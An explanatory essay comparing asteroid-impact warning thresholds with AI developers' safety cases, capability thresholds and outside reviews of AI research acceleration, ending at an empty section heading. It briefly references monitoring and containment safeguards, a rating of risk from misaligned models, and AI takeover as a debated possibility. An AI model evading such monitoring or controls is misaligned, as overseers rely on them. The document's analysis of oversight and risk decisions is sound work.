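OpenAI's safety cases are still at an early stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI ability.

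OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also required one review before staff could start using a research model and another before release. These reviews give the company fixed points at which to revise a case. Most of the safeguards it describes are containment and monitoring, so its cases don't rest mainly on a lack of dangerous abilities. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI also revises its reports on individual models when their abilities change, and reassesses them at least every six months. If progress doubles in speed, six months will bring as much of it as a year did before, so revising reports when abilities change matters more than reassessing them on a schedule.

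Anthropic publishes risk reports that work much like safety cases. In its August 2026 report, the company raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The report was less satisfactory on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public version described the work as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

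Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If errors in either direction were equally likely, a central estimate of 1.97 would mean nearly an even chance that the true figure was above two. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was more likely too high lowers that chance, but readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to two.

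METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration, and that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, set at about a doubling of the pace. Both judgements can be right, because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high. The review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed.

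On the same day, METR published its own estimate for October, which was again a factor of about two, though the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An unusually slow period before late 2025 may also have made the later acceleration look larger than it was. METR also based its judgement on other evidence, much of which is not public.

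The errors outside reviewers can correct depend on what the developer shows them. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only the internal report to work from for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Reviewers who see only a report can check its reasoning, but they can't easily tell whether the developer has left out an inconvenient result. For the November review, METR also had internal data and staff interviews, and could compare the public wording with the underlying figures.

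According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Outsiders therefore know what METR concluded but can't work out for themselves how far each piece of evidence should have moved the estimate.

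## Where should the threshold for action be set?

Asteroid-warning organizations and AI developers have tried to decide in advance which estimates should make them act. The International Asteroid Warning Network warns governments when an impact probability passes 1%. AI developers commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Lowering a threshold gives people more time to act but causes more false alarms.

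### How many false alarms does each threshold bring?

If the estimates are calibrated, one in 100 asteroids with an impact probability of 1% will hit Earth. Acting on all of them brings 99 false alarms for each real impact. For a threshold x:

false alarms per real event = (1 − x)/x

The maximum number of false alarms per impact is 999 at a threshold of 0.1%, 99 at 1%, nine at 10% and one at 50%. The actual number can be lower because an estimate often jumps past the threshold. If every asteroid's estimate jumped past 1% to 1.2%, there would be about 82 false alarms per impact.

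Whether 99 false alarms are too many depends on what each one costs.

Raising the threshold from 1% to 10% would remove at least 90 of every 100 alerts, and astronomers would still hear about every impactor they could keep tracking. The estimate for an asteroid that will hit passes both 1% and 10% on its way to 100%, so the higher threshold only delays the alert until the estimate climbs from one to the other. But if the asteroid fades from view while its estimate is at 5%, the estimate may not reach 10% until it is too late to do much.

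### When is a precaution worth its cost?

A precaution is worth taking when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. If the event has probability p, the precaution costs C, and it would avoid a loss of L, the rule is to act when

p > C/L

Suppose a shopkeeper can spend $2,000 on sandbags to prevent a flood from doing $100,000 of damage. The threshold for buying them is a 2% chance of a flood. Over fifty warnings of 2% each, the shopkeeper would spend $100,000 on sandbags and, on average, prevent $100,000 of damage. If sandbags stop only half the damage, they save $50,000 per flood and the threshold rises to 4%.

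This rule treats a certain loss of $2,000 and a 2% chance of losing $100,000 as equally bad. If the flood would bankrupt someone, they have reason to act at a lower probability, as does anyone facing an irreparable loss.

Each response has its own threshold. Searching old images for an asteroid takes a few people a few days, so it makes sense even at a very low impact probability, while building a spacecraft is justified only at a much higher one. Planners who take the cheap and reversible steps first will seldom face the expensive ones, because the p/x bound implies that at most ten of every 100 asteroids with a 1% impact probability should ever reach 10%.

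### The price of waiting

The cost–loss rule assumes that we must act now or never. Suppose an asteroid has a 3% chance of hitting Earth, a deflection mission costs $1 billion, and a successful mission would prevent $100 billion of damage. The threshold is 1%, so the mission seems worth starting. But if telescopes will show within three months whether the asteroid will hit, waiting cuts the mission's expected cost to $30 million, because there is a 97% chance that it won't be needed.

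Waiting can also make the mission less likely to succeed. If the delay lowers the chance of success from 100% to 90%, the expected extra damage is 3% × 10% × $100 billion, or $300 million, and waiting is still cheaper. If the delay lowers it to 60%, the expected extra damage is $1.2 billion, and planners should start at once. The two choices cost the same when the delay lowers the chance of success by about 32 percentage points.

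Waiting makes sense only while new information is on its way. *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), the notice IAWN sent on 29 January, projected that astronomers would lose sight of the asteroid after early April and not see it again until June 2028. By April, the impact probability might reach "a couple tens of percent", though it was more likely to fall below 1%. Each night of observation before April was therefore especially valuable, because a missed night couldn't be made up for three years.

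The value of an observation also depends on the alternatives. On 6 February, ESA asked whether NASA's Lucy spacecraft, then on its way to asteroids near Jupiter's orbit, could photograph 2024 YR4. Borzych reports that Lucy might have made the estimate of the asteroid's orbit ten times more precise, but at significant risk and cost. Telescopes on the ground could achieve the same improvement within a month, so NASA made no formal request.

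An earlier opportunity to observe the asteroid had passed before most people knew of the risk. The Goldstone radar in California might have been able to observe it until 29 December 2024 at the latest, but JPL was still confirming the asteroid's level 1 rating then and didn't tell NASA's planetary defence office until 31 December. NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed it until 2 January, but the astronomers there hadn't heard about the rating either.

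A false alarm would have done these observers little harm, and radar could have settled months earlier whether the asteroid would hit. The threshold for alerting them should therefore be far below the 1% at which IAWN alerts governments. NASA and IAWN have begun to move toward a lower threshold. They tested an automatic alert when 2025 FA22 reached level 1 in April 2025.

### What the asteroid thresholds require

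IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017) sets out three thresholds for action. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that would plan a mission to a threatening asteroid.

| Response | Impact probability | Asteroid's size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | above 1% | above 10 m | no limit |
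| SMPAG starts planning possible missions | above 1% | above 50 m | within 50 years |
| Preparations begin on the ground | above 10% | above 20 m | within 20 years |

IAWN and SMPAG call the 1% warning threshold a compromise between being "overly alarmist" and warning too late. They add that the public and governments can understand 1%, and that an occasional alert shows the network is working. None of these reasons compares the cost of acting with the losses it might prevent. An asteroid 300 metres across has 27,000 times the volume of one 10 metres across, so the same threshold can't suit the damage that both would do. A single threshold is easier to defend for a warning than for a more expensive response, because a warning costs about the same whatever the asteroid's size.

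Space agencies start planning missions at a lower impact probability than the one at which governments start preparing on the ground, because studying and deflecting an asteroid may take decades. Governments can leave evacuation plans until later, and their preparations also depend on knowing the risk corridor, the band of Earth's surface where the asteroid could strike.

Only the first threshold comes with a firm duty, which is to send a message. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs informed member states the day after IAWN's notice in January 2025, but they didn't have to do anything in response. A NASA directive separately requires the agency to notify other parts of the US government, but lets its planetary defence office decide when.

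2024 YR4 also met the criteria for mission planning. It was probably more than 50 metres across, its impact probability was above 1%, and the possible impact was less than eight years away. But on 5 February SMPAG decided it was too early to recommend specific missions, and planned to reconsider around the end of April. According to Borzych, the criteria are guidance, so SMPAG was free to wait. NASA expected to lose little time by waiting, since most of the useful observations would arrive before the asteroid faded.

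A later NASA study found that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could in theory have reached the asteroid in February 2027, before its close approach in December 2028. Waiting until early May to act would have used up three of the ten months before the launch. But Brent Barbee, who led the study, thought that nobody could currently prepare such a mission that quickly, so starting in February would probably not have made that launch possible. Having a spacecraft already built would have helped more than meeting earlier.

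Individual teams studied possible missions without a formal request. This was a sensible use of the waiting time, because a study is cheap and planners can drop it if the risk disappears. According to Borzych, the simulations of how the impact probability might develop improved the advice that NASA's leaders received. Even without a simulation, the p/x bound shows that an estimate of 1.3% had at most a 13% chance of ever reaching the threshold for preparations on the ground.

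Thresholds set in advance cover only the dangers that someone anticipated. None applied to impacts on the Moon, although the probability of one reached 4.3% and its debris could endanger satellites. Neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor such impacts.

### Will better telescopes bring more alerts?

The Rubin Observatory and NEO Surveyor are likely to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers find now, according to Borzych. Alerts at 1% need not increase tenfold, because calibrated estimates produce, on average, at most 100 such alerts per impact. Objects the size of 2024 YR4 strike about once in 5,000 years, or an average of 0.02 times per century. On average, then, at most two asteroids of this size should reach a 1% estimated probability of hitting Earth in a given century.

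Better telescopes can't raise that limit, but if they found nearly all of these asteroids within ten years, both alerts might come in the same decade. Smaller asteroids hit more often, so most future notices should concern objects not much larger than IAWN's minimum of 10 metres. All 13 asteroids that astronomers had found before impact by September 2026 were smaller than that, so the rule would not have required a warning for any of them.

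More discoveries may also leave more estimates unresolved. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* warns that small asteroids soon become too faint for telescopes on the ground, so follow-up observations, rather than discoveries, will limit how quickly astronomers can rule out impacts. The Webb telescope can see objects roughly 25 times fainter than ground-based telescopes, but many other projects compete for its time. NASA's request for standing Webb time for urgent asteroid cases failed.

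If an asteroid has a 3% chance of impact when it goes out of view for several years, planners can't count on new observations to settle the question in time. They have to apply the cost–loss rule to the 3% estimate, allowing for how much harder a mission would be after the asteroid returns to view.

The changes to the asteroid rules since 2025 are mainly meant to speed up communication. Besides the automatic alert, IAWN tested a shared online channel for observers. The 1% threshold appears to be unchanged.

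### Biological weapons and safeguards before proof

The asteroid rules state a probability, but AI capability thresholds usually describe an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and don't specify how sure the developer must be that a model has it. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI acted before they were sure that a model had such an ability.

Anthropic first applied its third level of safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. That level was for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains that Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, although it had not established that Opus 4 had the ability. The safeguards included tighter security against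 theft of the model and filters to block help with such weapons.

One of Anthropic's tests shows why the company found it hard to decide. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using Opus 4. The plans scored 25% on average without the model and 63% with it, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of five or more a significant added risk. The result was within the acceptable range, but the groups were small, and a modest error could have hidden a true ratio above 2.8.

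OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company's threshold for "High" capability in biology was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, but would treat it as High as a precaution and apply the matching safeguards.

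A later study in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Between June and August 2025, they attempted tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus. Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

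The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%), but none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

These results suggest that written plans overstate how much a model helps a novice at the bench. They don't show that the safeguards were unnecessary. Only four people in one group and five in the other finished, too few to tell whether the model made no difference or doubled the completion rate. The novices also used models from mid-2025, and newer models may help them more. In any case, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide on the safeguards before the results existed.

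### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

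In its independent assessment of 5 November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Mowshowitz, METR attributed most of the speedup to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it.

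Four days later, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

It makes sense to base an early warning on expected progress. We can expect the speed of AI research to rise, even though we can't expect a calibrated probability to rise on average. If Anthropic waited until it had clearly observed a doubling, it would knowingly act late. However, outsiders can't check an expectation against data, particularly when the company has redacted much of the evidence.

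Doubling the pace of AI progress may take much more help from AI than one would expect. Cotra notes that AI abilities depend on both better methods and more computing power. If the two contributed equally to past progress and only methods now improve faster, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, the work must speed up by the square of the speedup in methods. Cotra uses a range of two to three for the speedup in methods, so the work must be four to nine times as fast.

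Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough figure for today is ten, though Cotra calls it very uncertain. Staff at Anthropic informally report about twelve, but this adds only limited support because people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. METR had raised this problem, based on its own earlier research, when it criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February report. Even so, if AI helps build better AI, the pace could increase again soon after the threshold, leaving less time for safeguards than a steady doubling would.

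How sure should Anthropic have been before declaring the threshold met? The table shows how high the central estimate must be for the chance of a doubling to reach different levels. It assumes that METR's range of 1.3 to 3 has a 90% chance of containing the true factor, and that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Required chance that the pace has doubled | Central estimate needed |
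|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.8 |

With uncertainty this wide, the probability a company requires before acting matters more than small changes in the measurement. METR's estimate of about two implies a roughly even chance of a doubling. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's documents for two earlier models had already estimated the factor at 1.5 or more for one and about 1.7 for the other. If those estimates were similarly uncertain, a company that acted on a 10% chance would have acted before METR's assessment, while one that required 90% would still have been waiting in November.

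### "Cannot rule out" or "probability above x"?

Anthropic's standard for acting on Opus 4 was that it could not rule out the dangerous ability, while the asteroid rules require a probability above a stated level. These standards respond to poor evidence in opposite ways. Large measurement errors can dilute an impact probability enough to keep it below 1%, so nobody receives a warning. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, poor tests are a reason to add safeguards, and a developer who wants to avoid the safeguards has to produce better tests.

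This puts the burden of proof on the company that builds the model and knows it best. But it would be unworkable for asteroids. In April 2020, NASA's list contained 1,004 asteroids whose impact nobody could rule out, nearly all with tiny probabilities. Warning governments about each one would have told them very little.

AI testing may be approaching the same problem. METR thought it would need more hard tasks to find an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities by testing alone, so a company that relied only on tests would have had to treat the model as if it could automate long research projects. Kinniment and colleagues report that research abilities are becoming harder to measure. A strict "cannot rule out" standard could therefore soon apply to every leading model and no longer help tell them apart.

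Some critics still want developers to meet that standard. A thread quoted in *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, objects that a developer gave "very little evidence ruling out" a dramatic speed-up in AI research. The developer's models were scoring near the maximum on its tests, and its heaviest users reported a median twofold speed-up. The thread's author suspected that these reports were inflated, and another commenter didn't believe them at all. The disagreement is partly about who should have to provide evidence. Discarding the reports as unreliable would remove evidence that the model is dangerous without showing that it is safe.

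If action requires a stated probability, a developer can also stay below it by starting from a low prior and running weak tests. Narayanan and Kapoor object to government restrictions based on such numbers, but their objection is weaker when a company applies a cheap safeguard to its own product, because the company has to decide either way and a mistake does less harm.

The two standards are closer than they look, because no test can rule anything out completely. "Ruled out" has to mean that the probability is below some small level, and a developer who doesn't state that level has still chosen one. The cost–loss rule can help choose it. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million in their first year. If a model has the dangerous ability, there is a 1% chance that someone will use it that year to do $100 billion of damage, and safeguards would stop half of such attempts. The expected loss they avoid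 is

1% × $100 billion × 0.5 = $500 million

so the developer should add them when the probability that the model has the ability exceeds 2%.

In the earlier example with two tests, models that passed only the weak test still have a 2.3% chance of having the ability, so they need safeguards under this threshold. Models that the weak test flagged and the strong test cleared might seem to have passed in the same way, but their chance is 1.6%, so they don't need safeguards. If the possible damage were $1 trillion, the threshold would drop to 0.2% and both groups would need them. These figures are invented, and real estimates of the damage are likely uncertain by much more than a factor of ten. The calculation is still useful because critics can see which assumption they disagree with.

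### When the estimate falls again

A threshold for starting a precaution also needs a rule for ending it. Without one, 99 of every 100 precautions triggered at a 1% probability would continue for no reason. IAWN's alert for 2024 YR4 lasted 26 days, from 29 January to 24 February 2025. If precautions end quickly once the danger disappears, each false alarm does less harm, which justifies acting at a lower probability.

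IAWN kept the alert in place after the estimate fell below 1% on 20 February, and ended it only when the figure was 0.004%. This was sensible because an estimate just below a threshold can easily rise above it again.

Planners can use the p/x bound to choose the lower level. An estimate of 0.9% has at most a 90% chance of rising back to 1%. At 0.1% the chance is at most 10%, and at 0.004% it is at most 0.4%. If planners want no more than a one-in-ten chance of having to restore a precaution, they can lift it when the estimate falls to a tenth of the level that triggered it. They may want to wait longer if restoring it would be slow or expensive.

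Another reason to set a lower exit level for an AI model's safeguards is that building them often costs more than keeping them. Suppose that, of the $10 million in the example, $8 million goes to building the safeguards and $2 million to running them for a year. The developer should build them if the probability reaches 2%, and then keep them until it falls below $2 million/$500 million, or 0.4%. The model that the strong test cleared is at 1.6%, so the developer should keep any safeguards it already has, although that probability is too low to justify building new ones.

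A filter may be easy to build but repeatedly block legitimate researchers. The developer should review such a filter first, because it keeps disrupting research and is easy to restore. Security against theft of the model should stay longer, since nobody can undo a theft. Monitoring should usually stay longest because it can reveal that lifting the other safeguards was a mistake.

A year without incidents is weak evidence for lifting safeguards that may have prevented them. In the earlier example, such a year lowered an estimated risk of 10% to 5.3%, because a real danger had a 50% chance of causing an incident. If safeguards prevent 90% of those incidents, that chance falls to 5%, and a year without incidents lowers the estimate only to 9.5%. Controlled tests with the safeguards switched off would provide better evidence, provided the testers know how often their tests detect the ability.

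When Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4, it left open the option of removing or adjusting them if it concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. A laboratory trial such as the one by Hong and colleagues could inform that decision for models of the same generation. It couldn't justify lifting safeguards on a newer model, which needs its own estimate.

Anthropic changed its thresholds for both AI research and new biological and chemical weapons before its August 2026 risk report. Changing a threshold doesn't make any existing model safer. If a safeguard is no longer required after the change, the developer should still need the same evidence to remove it as under the old threshold.

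## How should a risk estimate that may soon change be made public?

When astronomers told the public about the asteroid 2024 YR4 in January 2025, they knew their estimate of its impact probability would soon change. They expected it to rise at first and then, most likely, fall to zero. They were better prepared to explain this than astronomers had been in 1998, when one of them announced a possible collision that the data had already ruled out.

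### The 1998 announcement

On 11 March 1998, Brian Marsden, director of the Minor Planet Center, which collects the world's asteroid observations, sent astronomers a circular about the asteroid 1997 XF11. He calculated that it would pass 46,000 kilometres from Earth in October 2028 and was "virtually certain" to come closer than the Moon. His note for journalists added that a collision was unlikely but "not entirely out of the question". An asteroid that size could kill hundreds of millions of people, and the story made headlines worldwide.

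Marsden gave no odds, so other astronomers worked them out from his wording. Their quick calculation, described by Chapman (1999) in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, treated the uncertainty region as a circle and compared Earth's area with the circle's, which gave a probability of at least 0.1%. The region was actually a long, narrow strip, and Earth lay to one side of it. Marsden (1999) accepted in *1997 XF11* that the asteroid could not have come within 30,000 kilometres of Earth's centre in 2028 unless some unusual force had changed its path.

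Other astronomers could not check the result in advance, because Marsden normally kept new observations to himself for a month. Once he released them, colleagues in California and Helsinki found within hours that the chance of a collision was essentially zero. According to *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998* (Chapman, 1998), two astronomers asked Marsden that evening to publish a correction. He refused, and at noon the next day he was still telling reporters that the asteroid could hit. He withdrew the warning later that day, citing newly found images from 1990. The public therefore heard that new data had removed the danger, although the observations from December 1997 had been enough to exclude it.

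The 0.1% came from a faulty calculation, whereas the 3.1% given for 2024 YR4 in February 2025 was a reasonable reading of the data available that day. The two changes would have looked much alike to a newspaper reader, so an agency that withdraws a figure should say whether it has new data or has found a mistake.

Chapman wanted astronomers to share observations immediately and to check each other's results before announcing them. Marsden replied that everyone had been ignoring the asteroid, and that his announcement had led astronomers to find the 1990 images. Chapman answered that Marsden could have telephoned the few people likely to have such images. Chapman was right about 2028, since Marsden could have asked for old images without mentioning a collision. But the asteroid did deserve more attention, as Marsden said, because the data still allowed impacts in later decades until the 1990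 images ruled them out.

The words "virtually certain" also misled people. A later analysis by the astronomer Karri Muinonen found that the data had implied a 72% chance that the asteroid would pass closer than the Moon. It will pass at more than twice the Moon's distance. Readers would have been less surprised if Marsden had given them the 72% figure.

Astronomers were more careful the following year. A team that had found a possible impact by the asteroid 1999 AN10 in 2039 asked experts to review the calculation before the press heard of it (*News Archive*, 1999). They could wait because the possible impact was 40 years away and its probability was far below the background risk. Checking is harder when time is short. On 13 January 2004, astronomers could not rule out an impact within two days and had to consider whether to tell governments or the public, according to SpaceRef.

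### Rewording the Torino Scale

Correct odds could still cause alarm. After a British government centre publicised an impact that might happen in 2014, one headline read "Armageddon set for March 21, 2014", according to NASA. More observations soon ruled out the impact. Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's near-Earth object office, complained in Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* that people saw NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next. He thought this damaged the office's credibility.

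The International Astronomical Union's working group responded by rewriting the Torino Scale. It also settled a disagreement about secrecy firmly in favour of openness, MIT News (2005) reported. For asteroids at levels 2 to 4, the group replaced "meriting concern" with "attention by astronomers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asteroid Danger Scale Revised to Be Less Alarming*. It also added the sentence saying that new observations would most likely return an asteroid to level 0. Richard Binzel, who created the scale, confirmed in The Planetary Society's *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* that the calculations had not changed.

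The added sentence is accurate for most asteroids, but level 3 covers any probability from 1% to near certainty. An asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 with a 60% chance of hitting Earth would still be given the same reassuring sentence, which would be false.

### Explaining the rise in advance

By the time 2024 YR4 reached level 3, agencies had a standard way to explain it. According to Borzych, ESA advised its European partners on 29 January 2025 to give the known facts, avoid speculation, point out that a 1% chance of impact is a 99% chance of a miss, and say that more data were coming. ESA also said publicly that the figure would probably rise before it fell, so the increases in early February matched what people had been told.

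ESA also warned that the estimate might not reach zero before the asteroid faded from view. This mattered because people can easily mistake a forecast that the number will fall for a promise that nothing will happen.

One of ESA's explanations was less successful. On 6 February, ESA published a picture of 500 possible positions along a line about 2 million kilometres long, and said that dividing Earth's width by the line's length gave the 1.8% risk. Anyone who did the division would have got about 0.6%. ESA added that the positions were denser near Earth, which accounts for the difference. A reader pointed out the uneven density in the comments.

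Borzych judges the communication a success overall. Journalists most often asked why the probability kept changing, and the agencies' consistent answers helped them understand why. Most articles were factual. The review relies on internal emails, about 70 major articles and interviews with people involved, so it shows what the press reported but not what the public understood or whom they trusted.

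The worst error was in a newspaper's map of the corridor on Earth where the asteroid might strike. NASA had decided not to publish such a map because it would leave out the much longer stretch of space where the asteroid would pass safely. An amateur then posted a fairly accurate one. The newspaper redrew it with the corridor crossing several countries that were not on the original, and smaller papers copied the mistake. An official map showing both the corridor and the space around Earth might have made this mistake less likely, though it could also have caused alarm in the countries along the corridor.

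NASA was also slower than ESA. It made few statements at first, to avoid dramatising a risk that would probably disappear. Its staff needed approval from senior managers to publish even a summary. A few outlets concluded that NASA wasn't engaged. JPL's asteroid centre has since suggested that NASA approve a standard page in advance that would give the current odds, the asteroid's size and orbit, its Torino level and when telescopes will be able to see it.

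### Do false alarms cost trust?

Yeomans's worry about credibility is plausible, but there have been too few asteroid alerts to test it. Weather warnings provide better data. In the United States, about three-quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared the casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of earlier warnings in the same area that had been false. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher, after allowing for other differences between the tornadoes. This is the strongest evidence that false alarms do harm, because it is based on casualties rather than on what people say they would do. But Simmons and Sutter could not observe whether people had ignored the warnings, and areas with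 many false alarms may differ from others in ways they did not measure.

Surveys give mixed results on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed about 800 people and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. But the number of false alarms people thought they had experienced was unrelated to the actual number, which is odd, because people would presumably have to notice false alarms to lose trust in warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed the rate was high were, if anything, more likely to act.

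False alarms may make people somewhat less likely to respond to later warnings, but the evidence doesn't show that a few of them destroy trust. The effect could be smaller for asteroids, because most people who read about a 1% chance of impact don't have to do anything, whereas a tornado warning interrupts their day.

Experiments suggest that people make better decisions when forecasts include probabilities. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had participants decide, over a series of simulated nights, whether to salt a town's roads against ice. A computer advised them, with a different rate of false alarms for each group. Slightly fewer false alarms made no significant difference to whether participants followed the advice or how well they decided, but adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both.

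People also seem to tolerate being told that a figure is uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Disclosing uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. None of the experiments tested a 1% chance of an enormous disaster, which people may find much harder to interpret than a 30% chance of ice.

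### When earlier warnings came to nothing

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* that people shouldn't dismiss a warning just because earlier ones came to nothing. He imagines a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The harmless doses hadn't proved the doctor wrong, because the doctor had said only that each dose might be dangerous.

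Alexander's main numerical example concerns Western weapons for Ukraine. On one theory, each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking Russia into using a nuclear weapon. On the other, the chance is zero. Someone who starts out thinking the theories equally likely, and then sees three deliveries pass without a nuclear attack, should compare how well each theory predicted this:

0.98³/(0.98³ + 1) = 48.5%

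The probability of the worrying theory has dropped from 50% to 48.5%, so the three harmless deliveries are almost no evidence against it. The table repeats the calculation for other stated risks and longer runs of harmless events. A zero in the table means less than 0.01%.

| Risk stated for each event | After 1 harmless event | After 3 | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45% | 27% |
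| 10% | 47% | 42% | 26% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Repeated misses therefore count against a warner who gave high probabilities or issued many warnings. A single miss damages the credibility of someone who said 90%. If the warner said 2% each time, it would take 146 harmless events to lower the probability of the worrying theory to 5%. Alexander makes the same distinction with an invented pundit who predicts before every election that the winner will become a dictator. Listeners should lose trust quickly if the pundit says 98% each time, but slowly if the pundit says 2%.

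The drug example differs from the table because the risk grows with each dose. Alexander thinks AI is similar. He writes that it would be surprising if AI could never hack important systems or help terrorists, so the question is when it will be able to.

How much this helps the person giving the warning depends on whether the danger must come eventually. Suppose a drug is certain to become toxic at one of ten doses, each equally likely. The first dose has a 10% chance of being toxic. If the first five are harmless, the sixth has a 20% chance, because one of the remaining five must be toxic. An asteroid's impact probability rises for the same reason when Earth stays inside a shrinking strip.

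Suppose there is also a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at all ten doses. The risk from the next dose still rises, from 5% at the start to 6.7% after five harmless doses, but the chance that any of the ten is toxic falls from 50% to 33%. The patient should be a little more careful about the next dose but less worried about the drug as a whole.

People who disagree about AI often disagree about which of these cases applies. Alexander's claim that the danger must come is convincing for hacking, but it is a much stronger claim when applied to an AI takeover, and a sceptic can reasonably doubt that a takeover is inevitable.

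### GPT-2 and a warning nobody could score

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but declined to release the full version. The announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, listed possible misuses such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and planned to discuss it again in six months. Many headlines left out these caveats and described GPT-2 as an AI too dangerous to release.

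OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two graduate students had published their own copy. Critics have since treated the episode as a false alarm.

OpenAI had claimed that people might misuse the model. It didn't give a probability, a period in which the misuse would happen, or a result that would show the concern was mistaken. The absence of serious harm is strong evidence against OpenAI's judgement if it meant a 90% chance of such harm, but almost no evidence either way if it meant 2%. Readers had to guess the probability, as astronomers did with Marsden's circular, and many guessed a high one.

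The precaution was minor and easy to reverse, so even a low probability of harm could have justified it. It would be a mistake to use GPT-2 as evidence that today's far more capable models are harmless. The patient made the same kind of mistake by inferring from 500 milligrams that 1,000 would be safe.

### Christiano's three-year warning

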